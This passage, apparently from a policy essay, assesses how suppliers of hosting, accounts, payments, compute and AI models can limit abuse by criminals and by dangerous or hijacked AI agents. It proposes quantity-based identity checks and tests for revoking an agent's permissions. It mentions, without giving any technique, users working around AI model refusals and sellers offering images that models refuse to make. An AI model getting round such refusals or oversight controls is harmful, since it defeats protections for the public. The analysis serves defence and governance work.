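| Hosting | Blocklisting all of a host's addresses | Complaints from individual victims |
| Accounts | Suspending accounts soon after sale, and phone checks while cheap numbers were scarce | Seizing one marketplace |
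| Cash-out | Complaints to card networks, which could penalise the sellers' banks | Closing one guarantee market |
| Human labour | Nothing tested in use | Terms that disclaim responsibility |
| Other AI systems | Models that refuse harmful requests | Refusals by one model when another complies |

The most effective measures threatened something the supplier wanted to keep. Spamhaus's blocklist could stop a host's honest customers from sending e-mail, and card networks could fine the banks that served software pirates. A seizure removes one seller, and the other sellers can take its customers. However, researchers have learned much of what they know about these markets from seized records.

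Screening and identity checks worked by making each attempt more expensive. Twitter's suspensions and Google's phone checks, for example, raised the price of accounts. The phone checks became less effective when sellers found cheaper phone numbers, and a higher price does little to stop a buyer who needs only one account.

Refusals by AI models deserve more credit than they usually get. Hughes and colleagues argue that even safeguards people can get around add enough friction to keep criminals from building large, stable operations on the models. Forum users' complaints about short-lived workarounds probably exaggerate how well refusals work, since people who find a reliable workaround have good reason to keep quiet. But the researchers also found sellers charging for images that mainstream models refuse to make, and customers wouldn't pay for something they could easily get free. The researchers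 suggest tracking the price of such services to measure how well the safeguards work.

### Safeguards that suppliers could apply

Safeguards based on a model's capabilities take effect when the model reaches a certain score. A supplier could instead apply safeguards when a customer buys enough of a product or service to make an agent dangerous or hard to stop. This rule would cover any model the agent was running, including one released the day before.

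AgentMail's limit of ten e-mails a day until a person verifies the mailbox is an early example. The limit would work better if it applied to all of an owner's mailboxes together, since 100 unverified mailboxes can send 1,000 e-mails a day. Chip rental companies could identify every customer who rents more than one eight-chip server, a far lower threshold than the one in the new US rule on remote access. Payment companies could ask who owns a wallet once its spending exceeds $1,000 a month, and hiring sites could compare all the jobs one customer has posted.

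These checks work best where supply is concentrated. If 19 of 20 companies selling phone numbers identify their customers, an agent can still go to the twentieth. It has far fewer alternatives if Circle freezes its USDC or if the few companies that rent out large clusters all turn it away. Checks on mailboxes and small servers will probably not stop a determined buyer, but they can slow bulk abuse and leave records for investigators.

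Identity checks also exclude honest people. Some have no accepted documents or live in a country that payment companies won't serve, and others, such as activists, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Limits on quantity would affect few of these people, because somebody running one small agent would rarely reach them. Regulators should also watch for companies that use safety as an excuse to shut out a competitor's agents.

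Some safeguards have to stay with the model. No supplier of accounts or servers can tell whether a model gives good advice on making a biological weapon. Refusals also depend on the model's developer, and some protections can't be applied once a model's weights are published.

A hijacked agent's most important supplier is the organisation that gave it access. Manky recommends practical tests of whether a company can detect misuse, interrupt the task and revoke the agent's permissions. A company could run such a test before it lets an agent make payments, and again whenever it gives the agent new authority.
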